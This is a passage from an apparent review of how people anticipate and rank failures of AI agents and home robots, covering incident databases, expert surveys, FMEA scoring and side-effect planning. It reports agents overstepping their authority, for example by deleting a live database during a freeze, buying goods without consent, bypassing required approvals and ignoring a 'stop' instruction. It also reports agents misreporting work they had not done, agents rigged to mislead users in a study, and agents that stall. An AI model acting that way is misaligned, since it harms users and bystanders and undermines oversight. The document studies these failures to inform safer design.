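A's average loss is 0.10 × 32 = 3.2, slightly worse than B's. Most people who read this description choose B. In a typical experiment on experience, people see only two buttons, with no description. Each click shows one outcome from that option, and they can click as often as they like before making a choice that counts. Most people who learn about the options this way choose A. Across many experiments with one risky and one safe option, the share of people making a given choice differed by an average of 18.7 percentage points between description and experience.

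Small samples are one reason for the gap. Someone who tries option A six times has a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of never seeing the loss. According to *Experience and rationality under risk*, the researchers who first described the gap attributed it to small samples and recency, the tendency to give more weight to recent outcomes.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. If an agent leaked private information once in every 5,000 tasks, a user would have to delegate about 3,466 tasks to have an even chance of at least one leak. At 20 tasks per working day, that would take around eight months, and the user would still have to notice the leak. Until then, the user could conclude from experience that the agent never leaks anything.

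Experience doesn't always make people take more risks. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) found that people chose differently after learning from experience than after reading a description, even when the risky option had two equally likely outcomes, so rare outcomes can't be the only cause. People who had learned from experience took more risks with gains than with losses, whereas people who read a description usually do the reverse. An agent's everyday failures might therefore affect people differently from its rare ones. The worst failures are both rare and extreme, and according to *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, researchers have generally studied those two features separately.

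The description-experience gap does not explain the ratings of agent failures very well. It usually arises because people who learn from experience have seen too little of the bad outcome, but participants here who had seen the failure were calmer. Heavy users who had never seen it were more worried, even though they had plenty of trouble-free experience. The gap is also mainly about how much weight people give to a probability, whereas participants rated severity by how bad the failure was or would be when it happened. The gap may be more relevant to willingness to delegate, where people must consider how likely the failure is to happen again.

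### Why might experienced users be calmer?

If the difference is real and not a product of the questionnaire, there are at least three possible reasons for it.

People may have learned that the failure is manageable. Someone who has recovered from an unwanted change knows where to find the earlier version and how long it takes to restore. The practical remedies that experienced users described fit this explanation. If it is right, people who found a remedy should be calmer than people who had the same failure and found none.

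They may instead have become habituated, reacting less to failures because they keep happening. The person who redid the agent's work by hand could have had an efficient routine or could just have stopped expecting better. If habituation is the reason, people should grow calmer with each repetition, even when they have no remedy. The questionnaire recorded whether a failure had happened once or twice, several times or many times, but the published comparison combines the three answers.

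The third possibility is that the people who were badly affected stopped using agents, and nobody became calmer. Suppose a failure affects 100 users. It is minor for 80 of them, who rate its severity as 2. The other 20 lose important work and rate it as 5, so the average is 2.6. If 15 of those 20 give up on agents, the average among the remaining 85 is 2.2, although nobody has changed their rating. Mittal and colleagues recruited people who still used agents frequently, so their study would have missed most of those who stopped.

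Hertwig and Wulff describe a similar pattern called the hot-stove effect. A cat that has sat on a hot stove may avoid every stove afterwards, even cold ones, so it never learns that most are safe. People sometimes return to an activity after a bad experience, especially if they can't avoid it. In one study they cite, young drivers drove more carefully for about two months after a severe collision and then took more risks again, though still fewer than before. An employee whose company requires agents might likewise become more cautious after a failure and then partly relax, while a home user can stop using agents altogether.

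Cause and effect could also run the other way. A relaxed person delegates more tasks and supervises them less closely, and so has more chances to encounter each kind of failure.

Anthis and colleagues did control how many errors people saw in the diagram experiment, and found that more errors made people less willing to use the tool. This is better evidence about cause than a correlation, and it points in the opposite direction. But participants only watched the tool fail for a few minutes and could not correct it. Failures could put people off at first but bother them less once they learn to deal with them. Anthis and colleagues suggest studying how willing people are to experiment with a tool and learn from experience.

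Researchers could separate these explanations by following new users for a year and asking all of them, including those who quit, to rate the same scenarios every few months. If the ratings of people who keep using agents fall during the year, those people have become calmer, but if their ratings were low from the start, the more worried users have left.

Experience can teach people only about failures they discover. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback did not adjust their reliance on AI advisers to the advisers' quality, although their ratings partly reflected it. Even people who learned to rely less on bad advisers weren't sure whether the false claims were honest mistakes or deliberate, though these advisers had instructions to give false answers. A user could therefore work with an agent for months and become expert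 at handling its stalls and flattery, yet learn almost nothing about whether it bypasses security.

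## Do people foresee the failures that happen?

People foresee wrong answers fairly well, but they seem to overestimate their ability to notice when an agent is misleading them. Many published incidents involve a capable agent exceeding its authority, which fits none of the four concerns. The records on unhelpful systems and household robots are too limited to show whether people foresee their failures accurately.

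### Twelve failure modes

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, two public databases of reports of AI systems that caused harm or controversy. The researchers kept only cases in which something went wrong between a working system and the people who used or encountered it.

The researchers use "agent" broadly, so the 695 incidents involve chatbots, Amazon's Alexa voice assistant and Tesla's Autopilot as well as agents that write code or manage email. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy because a person took part at each step. In the other 242, coded as high autonomy, the system made decisions and acted on them, while people only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched.

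The table lists the 12 failure modes by the stage of use at which they occur. One incident can involve several modes, so the totals add up to 1,142. The last column is an interpretation.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low | High | Total | Nearest concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During use | Unclear role: people don't know that it is an AI, or in what capacity it is acting | 63 | 25 | 88 | Opacity |
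| During use | Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 | 224 | Opacity, often with incompetence |
| During use | Limited visibility: people can't see what the system is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 | 38 | Opacity |
| During use | Insufficient control: people can't easily pause, redirect or restrict it | 45 | 36 | 81 | None |
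| During use | Boundary violation: it does or reaches more than people thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 | 261 | None |
| After an error | Undetected failure: nobody notices before the error affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 | 152 | Incompetence and opacity |
| After an error | No timely intervention: people see the problem but have no chance to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 | None |
| After an error | Failed intervention: people try to stop it or hand over to a human, and this doesn't work | 25 | 17 | 42 | None |
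| After an error | No effective repair: people can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | 42 | Harm |
| Over time | Behavioural drift: its behaviour moves away from its role or from what people want | 43 | 13 | 56 | Incompetence or opacity |
| Over time | Overextended authority: permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 | 44 | None |
| Over time | Unhealthy dependency: people rely on it for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 49 | 5 | 54 | Harm |

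Boundary violations are the most common failure mode and account for almost the same share of low-autonomy incidents (37.5 per cent) as of high-autonomy ones (37.6 per cent). The shares of other modes differ much more. People had no chance to step in during 22 per cent of high-autonomy incidents but only 1 per cent of low-autonomy ones. Dependency appears in 11 per cent of low-autonomy incidents and 2 per cent of high-autonomy ones, since people can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot through conversation alone.

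### The same failure in a different form

Every mode occurs at both levels of autonomy, but Wang and colleagues found that it takes a different form at each. The next table gives a pair of examples for four of the modes.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear provenance | ChatGPT invented whole articles and attributed them to the *Guardian* | Amazon created product listings for independent shops without their knowledge, some with prices that didn't match the shops' own |
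| Undetected failure | A report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government contained invented references, which an outside academic found after publication | An agent wrote a faulty security check that went into more than 170 apps, one of which exposed 18,697 user records |
| Failed intervention | The companion chatbot Replika continued to make sexual advances after users rejected them | An agent went on deleting a woman's emails after she told it to stop, and more than 200 were gone by the time she reached her computer |
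| No effective repair | Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a journalist as a criminal, and the claim returned three days after its removal | An agent told to clear one project's cache deleted an entire section of the user's hard drive |

In the low-autonomy examples, the system usually produces a false or unwelcome statement that a person can still ignore or dispute, whereas the high-autonomy systems have often changed something before anyone reviews it.

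The finding that all 12 modes occur at both levels is weaker than it sounds. The researchers developed the categories from mostly low-autonomy incidents, and acknowledge that a set with more autonomous agents might have produced different categories. Some categories are also broad enough to cover very different failures. "Boundary violation" includes both an agent that bought something without permission and an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

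The incidents date from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones come mostly from the later years. Some of the differences could therefore be due to newer products or changes in what journalists report, rather than to autonomy.

### Why incident records don't show frequency

An incident enters these databases only if somebody notices it, somebody makes it public and somebody adds it to the collection:

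recorded incidents = failures × share noticed × share published and collected

Suppose that in one year agents ask a million needless questions and delete 200 company databases. Users notice all the questions, but only one becomes a news story, while one in ten deletions makes the news. The records then contain one needless question and 20 deletions, although the questions were 5,000 times as common.

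Press reports are likely to over-represent severe failures and familiar consumer products, and companies can keep their own failures quiet. Wang and colleagues also excluded 52 candidate incidents because no failure or harm had occurred, which removes near misses. A list of incidents leaves out the uses that went well, so even a complete list couldn't show how often an agent fails per task.

The databases are far from complete. Wang and colleagues compared entries with "agent" in the title and found 30 separate incidents, only six of which appeared in both databases. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 entries that their own search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of failure modes may be fairly complete even though the counts are incomplete.

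Wang and colleagues make the same point about their figures and draw no conclusions from differences in the counts. The table does not show that boundary violations happen six times as often as failed interventions.

### When a capable agent exceeds its authority

The 12 modes don't fit the four concerns well. Incompetence has no mode of its own, because the modes describe what happens between a system and people. An invented reference, for example, counts as "undetected failure" because nobody caught it. Harm doesn't separate the modes, since every incident had some negative consequence. No mode describes a capable system that refuses or stalls.

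The five modes marked "none" account for 488 of the 1,142 labels. These modes concern what a system is allowed to do and whether people can restrain it. The clearest example is overstepped authority, in which an agent does something it can do well but has no permission for.

A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card without his agreement. The agent was competent enough to find and order eggs, it wasn't unhelpful, and the only harm was financial. The concern about unexplained actions comes closest because he didn't expect the purchase, but even a perfect explanation wouldn't have resolved his main complaint, which would presumably be that the decision was his to make.

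In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a company whose founder was using it. He had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes and had declared a freeze. The agent reported only afterward that it had deleted the database without permission.

This was obviously harmful, and an agent that ignores a clear instruction is arguably also incompetent. But calling what the agent did harmful or incompetent leaves out that the founder had forbidden it. Deleting a spare copy that nobody needed would have broken the founder's rule without doing any damage.

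An agent that oversteps its authority can also affect people who don't use it. In a 2026 case, an agent testing what it could do with a gym's booking system reportedly removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it replied that it couldn't restore the member's place. The harm was small, but the member hadn't delegated anything to the agent and had no way to stop it.

Sometimes nobody realises how much authority an agent has. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights when it was assigned to fix a bug. This let it delete and rebuild part of the system without the required approval from two people, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

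The 261 boundary violations include the altered headshot and other failures that had little to do with permission to act, so they are not a count of cases like these. The 91 high-autonomy violations are probably a closer count, but some of those agents may also have misunderstood what people wanted.

People object when they see an AI overstep its authority. Participants in Banks's study criticised an AI that locked a worker out of a computer, and students disliked an agent that sent an email without showing it to them first. It is less clear that people would predict such failures, because the participants who imagined what could go wrong with a chatbot seldom had reason to think about purchases or deleted files.

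### What experts put first

Experts on AI risk have thought about these systems for longer, so their priorities offer another comparison. In a study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. Between rounds, they saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own, a procedure called the Delphi method.

The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over five years if nobody took extra precautions. They also chose up to three risks that worried them most. The lists below show the top five risks by each measure.

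| Rank | Expected severity, from 1 to 5 | Share of experts who chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competition between developers or states (3.49) | Concentration of power (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Concentration of power (3.47) | Loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%) |
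| 5 | False information (3.44) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

The first three severity scores are tied, and only 0.05 of a point separates first place from fifth, so it is safer to treat the first list as a group of serious risks than as a ranking.

Two of the 24 risks, "lack of capability or robustness" and "lack of transparency or interpretability", are close to the incompetence and opacity concerns. Neither appears in either list, although 127 of the 272 experts reported expertise in the first and 163 in the second.

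Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. Specialists may be especially worried about their own field, which makes the severity scores harder to compare. Everyone chose their top concerns from the full list, so those results don't have this problem. But people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts do, and 79 per cent of participants came from Europe or North America.

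Incompetence ranks much higher in the AI Risk Repository compiled by Slattery and colleagues. Lack of capability or robustness appears in 56 per cent of its source documents and accounts for 8 per cent of the risks. Only exposure to toxic content accounts for as large a share of the risks. Lack of transparency appears in 30 per cent of the documents and accounts for 3 per cent of the risks.

Slattery and colleagues describe four ways a system can lack capability or robustness. The kitchen robot, for example, may never have learned to hold a plate, or it may have learned only with dry plates, so it drops wet ones. Sunlight on its camera could cause it to make mistakes, or its designers could have left a bug in the software.

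These figures measure how often documents mention a risk, not how likely or serious it is. An author who wants a complete list will include incompetence whether or not they think it is the most serious problem. So experts may be like the people in the earlier invented example who named incompetence first but chose harm when asked what was worst.

None of the repository's 24 categories is specifically about a capable system that refuses or stalls, or about one that oversteps its authority. The closest category to overstepping is AI that pursues goals in conflict with human goals, which appears in 49 per cent of the documents. But that category also covers systems that seek power or resist control, which are very different from a system that buys eggs without permission.

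### Disagreeing about likelihood or about what matters

Experts and lay people seem to have different priorities. People who imagined failures of the invented chatbot Waso most often mentioned poor or false output, while the experts worried about weapons and the concentration of power. Of the experts' leading risks, only false information closely matches what these participants named.

But the two groups were answering different questions. When Travis M. asked the American public about AI as a whole, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came first. That list looks much more like the experts' concerns about disinformation and the concentration of power. Part of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing worries about one chatbot with worries about AI's effects on society. None of these studies asked both groups the same questions.

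The experts' severity scale also gives household failures low scores. It classes minor injuries and losses under $10,000 as "negligible", and serious injuries without loss of life as "minor". A broken plate would score 1 out of 5 and a scald no more than 2. A catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Someone could therefore agree with every expert rating and still worry most about accidents at home.

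People who answer the same question can still disagree about how often a failure will happen or how bad it would be. Suppose two colleagues are deciding whether an agent should manage a shared inbox. One thinks it will send something to the wrong person once in 100 tasks, and the other thinks once in 10,000. A log of the agent's work could settle that disagreement. But it couldn't settle one where both accept a rate of one in 1,000, and one considers a misdirected email embarrassing while the other considers it a breach of confidence.

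Saeri and colleagues similarly regard disagreement about who is exposed to a risk as mostly factual, because better evidence could in principle resolve it, and disagreement about who should be responsible as mostly about values. On severity, the experts differed most about the probability of a catastrophe, and there is often no history from which to calculate it.

The severity scores contain value judgements too, because the mean treats the steps between the five levels of harm as equal:

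mean severity = 1 × P(negligible) + 2 × P(minor) + 3 × P(substantial) + 4 × P(severe) + 5 × P(catastrophic)

A risk with an 80 per cent chance of negligible harm and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe scores 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. A risk with a 20 per cent chance of negligible harm and an 80 per cent chance of minor harm also scores 1.8 (0.2 + 1.6). Few people would consider a one-in-five chance of more than a million deaths equal to a high chance of some injuries, so someone could accept all the probabilities and still reject the ranking.

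The researchers chose to put permanent authoritarian rule at the same level of harm as a million deaths, but they acknowledge that the two may not be equally bad.

Overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' top concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been swayed by prominent risks outside their own fields, or may care about something the severity scale omits.

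Expert estimates of likelihood may also be wrong. In earlier research that Saeri and colleagues cite, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, did. The experts in this survey had no such record, so lay people who think a catastrophe is less likely than these experts do aren't necessarily underestimating it.

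### Do people notice when an agent misleads them?

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 participants who used AI agents in nine scenarios, with realistic tasks such as choosing a job candidate or dealing with email. The researchers set up the agents to mislead the participants, as an agent might if an outsider had tampered with it. The tasks did not suggest that this was a test of security.

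Only 8.6 per cent of participants (about 26 people) noticed an attack, and 2.7 per cent (about eight) identified it correctly. Yet 75.3 per cent felt confident they could perceive the risks of AI, and 97.0 per cent trusted AI agents.

Technical knowledge didn't reliably help. In some scenarios, IT specialists were more easily misled than other people. Li, Dai and colleagues think that specialists trusted the agent's process and paid too little attention to what it produced. Similarly, in the experiments with a browsing agent, people who missed errors often said that its steps looked reasonable. Habitual scepticism was more useful. Sceptical people noticed attacks at a rate 39.5 per cent higher than the others, although if that is a relative increase, most of them still noticed nothing.

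The 8.6 per cent figure applies to deliberate deception and shouldn't be used as a general rate for agents' mistakes. People who used the browsing agent caught a much larger share of errors, but they knew their job was to check. Participants in the deception study were concentrating on their tasks, as most people do when they use an agent at work.

The gap between confidence and performance is harder to dismiss, and it may also affect how people rank risks. Someone who expects to spot a misleading agent has little reason to fear one, and if they miss it, their experience will seem to prove them right. For every participant who noticed an attack, 10 to 11 did not. If anything similar happens outside experiments, very few such cases will reach an incident database.

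### Where expectations and records agree

People's expectations best match the recorded failures when it comes to false or poor output. People name it readily, and the records contain many examples, such as the invented *Guardian* articles and the made-up references in the Deloitte report. The experts also rated false information among the most severe risks. But these sources are not fully independent, because people read about invented references in the same press that supplies the databases. Participants' own use of chatbots is better evidence that they are right to expect errors.

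People are worse at anticipating failures that don't look like a bad answer to their question, such as Waso's refusal and the leaked phone number. They are most clearly wrong about their ability to notice deception, because the same study measured both how confident they were and whether they noticed it.

People may also overestimate their ability to supervise a system. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months, and had posted videos praising it, died when his car went under a lorry. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings. Months of safe driving had given him little reason to expect a crash. We can't tell from one case how common this is, and the surveys don't measure whether people expect to stay alert or to be able to stop a system in time.

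People may also overlook harm to outsiders, since most surveys ask them to imagine themselves as the user. But the experts rated people affected by AI, even those who never use it, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks. We can't tell whether lay people would do the same, because researchers have rarely asked them.

Unhelpfulness can't be judged from the incident records. Stalling and wasted resources were the largest group of complaints on Reddit, but none of the 12 categories covers them. An agent that runs all night without finishing a job will annoy its owner but is unlikely to make the news, so complaints are better evidence that this happens.

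The records also provide little evidence about the kitchen robot, because they consist mainly of software failures, so we can't use them to judge whether people worry too much or too little about scalds. We also can't use them to test the public's tendency to overlook failures in how companies develop AI, because Wang and colleagues excluded cases that arose only from a company's handling of data.

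A better test would be to ask new users which failures they expect, then have independent reviewers check complete logs of what the users' agents did. The logs would include needless questions that users don't report and any unauthorised changes they miss.

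## How can designers use people's priorities?

Designers can learn from people's priorities how bad a failure would be for those who live with the system, and which decisions those people want to keep for themselves. Priorities are a much poorer guide to how often a failure happens or whether anyone would notice it. A designer with limited time needs both kinds of information to decide what to fix first, and how the designer combines them can change which failure that is.

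### Scoring failures before they happen

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to combine them. The American military wrote an early procedure for it in 1949, and engineers now use it for products from cars to medical devices. A team lists the ways a product could fail and gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10:

- **Severity (S):** how bad the effect would be
- **Occurrence (O):** how often the failure is likely to happen
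- **Detection (D):** how hard it is to catch the failure, where 10 means that nobody is likely to catch it

The team then multiplies the scores and starts work on the failure with the highest result:

risk priority number = S × O × D

The following scores for a home robot are invented.

| Failure | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to load the dishwasher | 2 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Drops a knife near a child | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
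| Moves medicine without telling anyone | 6 | 3 | 9 | 162 |
| Constantly asks for permission | 2 | 9 | 1 | 18 |

The moved medicine ranks first, although the knife is more serious and the other two failures are much more common. It scores three times as high as the knife because people are very unlikely to notice it. Scoring failures this way helps correct for surveys and complaints, which tend to miss hidden failures.

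But the result depends on what "detection" means. In a car factory, it usually means the chance that the maker's checks will catch a fault before the car reaches a customer. The scores above rate how hard it is for somebody in the house to notice the failure. The knife scores only 3 because everyone hears it hit the floor, but by then it is too late to protect the child. If the team scored how hard it is to catch the failure in time to prevent an injury, the knife might get a 9. Its total would then be 9 × 2 × 9 = 162, the same as the medicine.

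### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

The usual objection to the risk priority number is that it multiplies ordinal scores, which give an order but not distances. A severity of 6 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were.

Suppose the team replaces its severity scores with rough costs of £2 for a score of 2, £60 for a 6 and £9,000 for a 9. The failures are still in the same order of severity, and the team has learned nothing new about the robot. But the medicine now comes to 60 × 3 × 9 = 1,620 and the knife to 9,000 × 2 × 3 = 54,000, so the knife is far ahead.

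Very different failures can also get the same total. A failure with a severity of 1, an occurrence of 6 and a detection score of 9 hardly matters to anyone, but its total is 54, the same as the knife near the child. Ties are common because only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible totals. Small disagreements can have large effects too. If one engineer gives the medicine an occurrence of 4 instead of 3, its total rises by 54, as much as the knife's entire score.

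In 2019, two car industry bodies, the American AIAG and the German VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores with a table of "action priorities". The team looks up its three scores in the table and finds a high, medium or low priority. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. This prevents a trivial failure from ranking with a deadly one just because it is common and hard to catch. But a very severe failure can still get a low priority if it is rare enough.

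A lookup table still relies on value judgements, because someone had to decide which combinations deserve a high priority, but it makes those decisions easier to see and argue about than multiplication does.

### Who should supply each score?

Lay people can help designers most by judging how severe failures are. An owner knows how much he would mind a broken plate, which an engineer can't work out from the price. Users can also say which failures would make them stop using a system. In the scenario study by Mittal and colleagues, bypassing a security control deterred experienced users more than the other failures did, and their willingness to delegate afterwards averaged 2.14 out of 5.

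Severity isn't entirely a matter of opinion, though. The owner may think a missed heart tablet is a nuisance, while a pharmacist knows that missing that drug is dangerous. It makes sense to tell people the likely consequences before asking how bad they would be.

Estimating occurrence requires test data or logs, because people tend to report the failures that are easy to notice. Measuring detection requires a test in which people use the system for an ordinary purpose without being told to look for mistakes. The deception experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues showed that asking people whether they would notice a failure is unreliable. In the medicine example, researchers could have the robot move a harmless dummy packet and record how long the household takes to notice.

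### Planning around side effects

A team can only score the failures it thinks of. A robot told to push a heavy box across a room may push it over a clean rug because its designers gave it no information about rugs. Researchers call this a negative side effect, meaning an unintended and unwanted effect of pursuing a goal.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed a way for a robot to learn about such effects after people start using it. They developed the method further in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022). The robot collects feedback about which actions cause side effects, learns to predict a penalty for each action, and then makes a new plan. The main task still has priority, but the robot may do it slightly less well than it could. The permitted loss is the slack,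 written δ:

minimise the expected side-effect penalty of plan π

subject to V(π) ≥ V* − δ

V(π) is how well the plan is expected to do on the main task, and V* is the best that any plan could do.

Suppose the robot can move the box along three routes. Each move takes one minute, and each square of rug the box crosses adds a penalty of 5.

| Route | Minutes | Side-effect penalty | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
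| Straight across the rug | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Across one corner of the rug | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| All the way round | 26 | 0 | 6 |

With no slack, the robot has to go straight across the rug. With two minutes of slack, it crosses only the corner, and with six minutes it avoids the rug.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. The planner finds the best plan, then forbids every action that causes a side effect and finds the best plan again. The slack needed is the difference between the two values, here 26 − 20 = 6 minutes. If no plan remains after the ban, the robot can't do the job without a side effect, and a person has to decide how much slack to allow.

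This calculation leaves out whether avoiding the last bit of damage is worth the extra time. The owner might prefer a slightly dirty corner to waiting another four minutes, but a robot with six minutes of slack will always go all the way round. With too much slack, the robot may avoid side effects by not doing the job at all. The amount of slack therefore sets the balance between damage and unhelpfulness.

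The method enforces the limit at each decision by letting the robot consider only actions whose expected value is within (1 − γ)δ of the best action's. δ is the slack, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later losses count for less. With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 6, the robot can give up at most 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 at each decision. Even if it gives up 0.3 every time, the discounted total can't exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.05 = 6. But this rule is stricter than the overall limit, because it can exclude a detour whose total loss is within the slack if most of that loss comes from a single turn.

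### What will users tolerate?

The right slack and penalties depend partly on users' preferences, so designers need to know what users will accept. In *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (2021), Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein asked people about a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car. Respondents would generally tolerate side effects that didn't threaten safety, but wanted the system to minimize them. They said they would trust it less if it didn't improve over time. They were also willing to help by giving feedback or making small changes to their surroundings.

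These answers support giving the main task priority when the side effect is a dirty rug. They are weaker evidence about how much slack to set, because people were predicting their reactions to imagined damage. Someone who would forgive one scratch on a skirting board may be less forgiving after a month of scratches.

The feedback method doesn't suit every failure in the FMEA example, because Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict it to side effects that are not critical to safety and that appear immediately after an action. A knife near a child fails the first condition. The medicine probably fails both, since the owner misses his dose hours after the robot moves the packet.

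For dangerous failures, a designer can reverse the order and put safety before the task. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) describes a planner that first keeps a simulated robot as far as possible from obstacles and then looks for a short path. Many paths are equally safe, so the planner can shorten the route while keeping the clearance within a tolerance that the user sets. A planner could instead add the two goals together with weights, but one choice of weights produced paths of very different lengths, and another put no limit on how much clearance the robot could lose.

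Designers can't assume that the tolerance in such methods represents what users will accept. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a system learns one goal and then works on the next while keeping its performance on the first almost unchanged. The tolerance is the small loss allowed on the first goal. It is there to make the mathematics work, and the researchers shrink it as learning continues.

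People can also change the robot's surroundings instead of the robot. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) reports that such changes can reduce side effects without affecting the robot's ability to do its job. Saisubramanian and colleagues point to Amazon, which covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. In the kitchen, the owner could put his tablets in a cupboard that the robot can't open. The robot wouldn't need to learn anything about medicine, but the owner would have to know about the problem.

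### Matching the measure to the concern

Different concerns need different measures, and a measure that reduces one concern can make another worse. The next table pairs concerns with measures, and these pairings are an interpretation.

| Concern | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Allow only tasks that the system has passed tests on | The tests may leave out conditions in the user's home, such as wet plates |
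| Harm | Require approval before irreversible actions | People may approve without reading |
| Opacity | Show the plan beforehand and evidence of the result afterwards | People may overlook the important detail |
| Unhelpfulness | Limit running time, and let the system take steps that people can undo without asking | Some effects turn out to be harder to undo than they looked |

A team can estimate the effect of each measure by scoring the failure again. If the robot announced whenever it had moved medicine, the detection score might fall from 9 to 2 and the total from 162 to 36. If the robot wasn't allowed to touch medicine, the occurrence score might fall from 3 to 1 and the total to 54. The announcement scores slightly better, but unlike the ban, it only helps if somebody is at home to hear it.

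Mittal and colleagues recommend that AI agents agree a plan with the user before a task. If the task is important or the instructions are vague, they also recommend a dry run, which previews the whole job without carrying it out. In a dry run of the kitchen, the owner could see the tablets going into the drawer and object. He might still miss them among 80 other items, so the preview would need to highlight medicine.

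During a task, the agent could group its actions by goal instead of listing every step. The user could then intervene when the job starts to change, without having to approve each action. Afterwards, the software could provide screenshots or a short video replay, which are stronger evidence than the agent's own report because agents sometimes report work they haven't done.

Some experienced users already do much of this by hand. One participant told the agent not to write any code until they had agreed what the job involved. The participant also limited the agent's time and number of attempts, and required approval before it expanded the task. These rules guard against incompetence, opacity and wasted time reasonably well, if the agent follows them.

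Replit's agent disobeyed instructions when it deleted the database, so it is safer to have separate software hold deletions, payments and messages until a person approves them. The agent then can't skip the approval.

Approval works best when the agent seldom needs it. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025) lists six things an agent should be able to do for its user. One is to ask for clarification whenever uncertainty could change the outcome. By that rule, the kitchen robot should ask before moving a packet it can't identify, but not before moving a cup that could go on either of two shelves. Another is to learn the user's preferences so it has fewer questions to ask. Fewer questions could annoy people less, but they may find it unsettling when a robot has learned their routine.

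D'Oro and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities can conflict, for instance when a more capable agent is harder to understand. Their list omits speed and responsiveness, although users often complain about slow and stalled agents. They propose the list to designers but don't test whether agents that follow it fail less often.

Designers can also start from people's concerns and look for a feature that addresses each one. Fenn and colleagues did this with their mind maps of soft and rigid robots. They suggest durable materials for soft rescue robots, which people feared would break, and backup systems for rigid ones in case a part fails. They also recommend fail-safes for soft assistive robots and attention to data security for rigid ones.

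A designer who followed the last suggestion literally could make a serious mistake, because a soft robot with a camera can leak data as easily as a rigid one. Fenn and colleagues explain that the "rigid" concerns are the ones people wrote down before they read about soft robots, and many may apply to both. The table is more useful as a list of things to check than as a guide to which robot has which problem.

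### Do these measures reduce failures?

There is little evidence that designs based on people's priorities reduce the damage autonomous systems do in everyday use. Most of the available tests measure only whether people like a feature or notice an error. Even in these tests, a new display for a browsing agent made little difference.

Mittal and colleagues searched for research on agent failures and found 214 influential papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar items. Only 20 of them concerned agents that act for a user and have to meet that user's expectations. Researchers in other fields may already have some of the tools. For instance, aviation researchers have studied pilots who stick to a plan after circumstances have changed, a problem agents also have.

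Saisubramanian and colleagues did test ways of teaching a robot about side effects, in two simulations. In one, a robot pushed a box across a grid with areas that it could dirty. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. They compared several kinds of human feedback:

- **Approval:** the person accepts or rejects individual actions. A strict person rejects anything with a side effect, so the robot can't tell a mild one from a severe one. A lenient person rejects only severe ones, so the robot never learns about the others.
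- **Correction:** the person watches the robot, stops it when it does something unacceptable and tells it what to do instead.
- **Demonstration:** the person does the whole task, and the robot treats any difference from its own plan as a possible side effect. It learns nothing about situations that the person didn't demonstrate.

With correction, the robot needed relatively few examples. Strict approval also reduced side effects considerably. These results are encouraging for oversight, but they come from small simulated worlds where a side effect always followed the same action. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that correction needs constant supervision, which few owners would provide, and that people may find it hard to judge a single action without seeing what the robot is trying to do.

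A better test would give some households a robot with previews, approval and undo, and others the same robot without them. Researchers would compare the damage, the unfinished jobs and the time people spent supervising. If they measured only damage, a robot that did almost nothing would look like a success.

### How much control do people want at home?

People seem to want more control when more is at stake. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people about four versions of the same household robot. Participants rated how much they would feel in control of each one, from 1 to 5. The table shows the ratings predicted by the researchers' statistical model of what affected this feeling.

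| How the robot works | Predicted feeling of control |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| It acts alone after the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts alone as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
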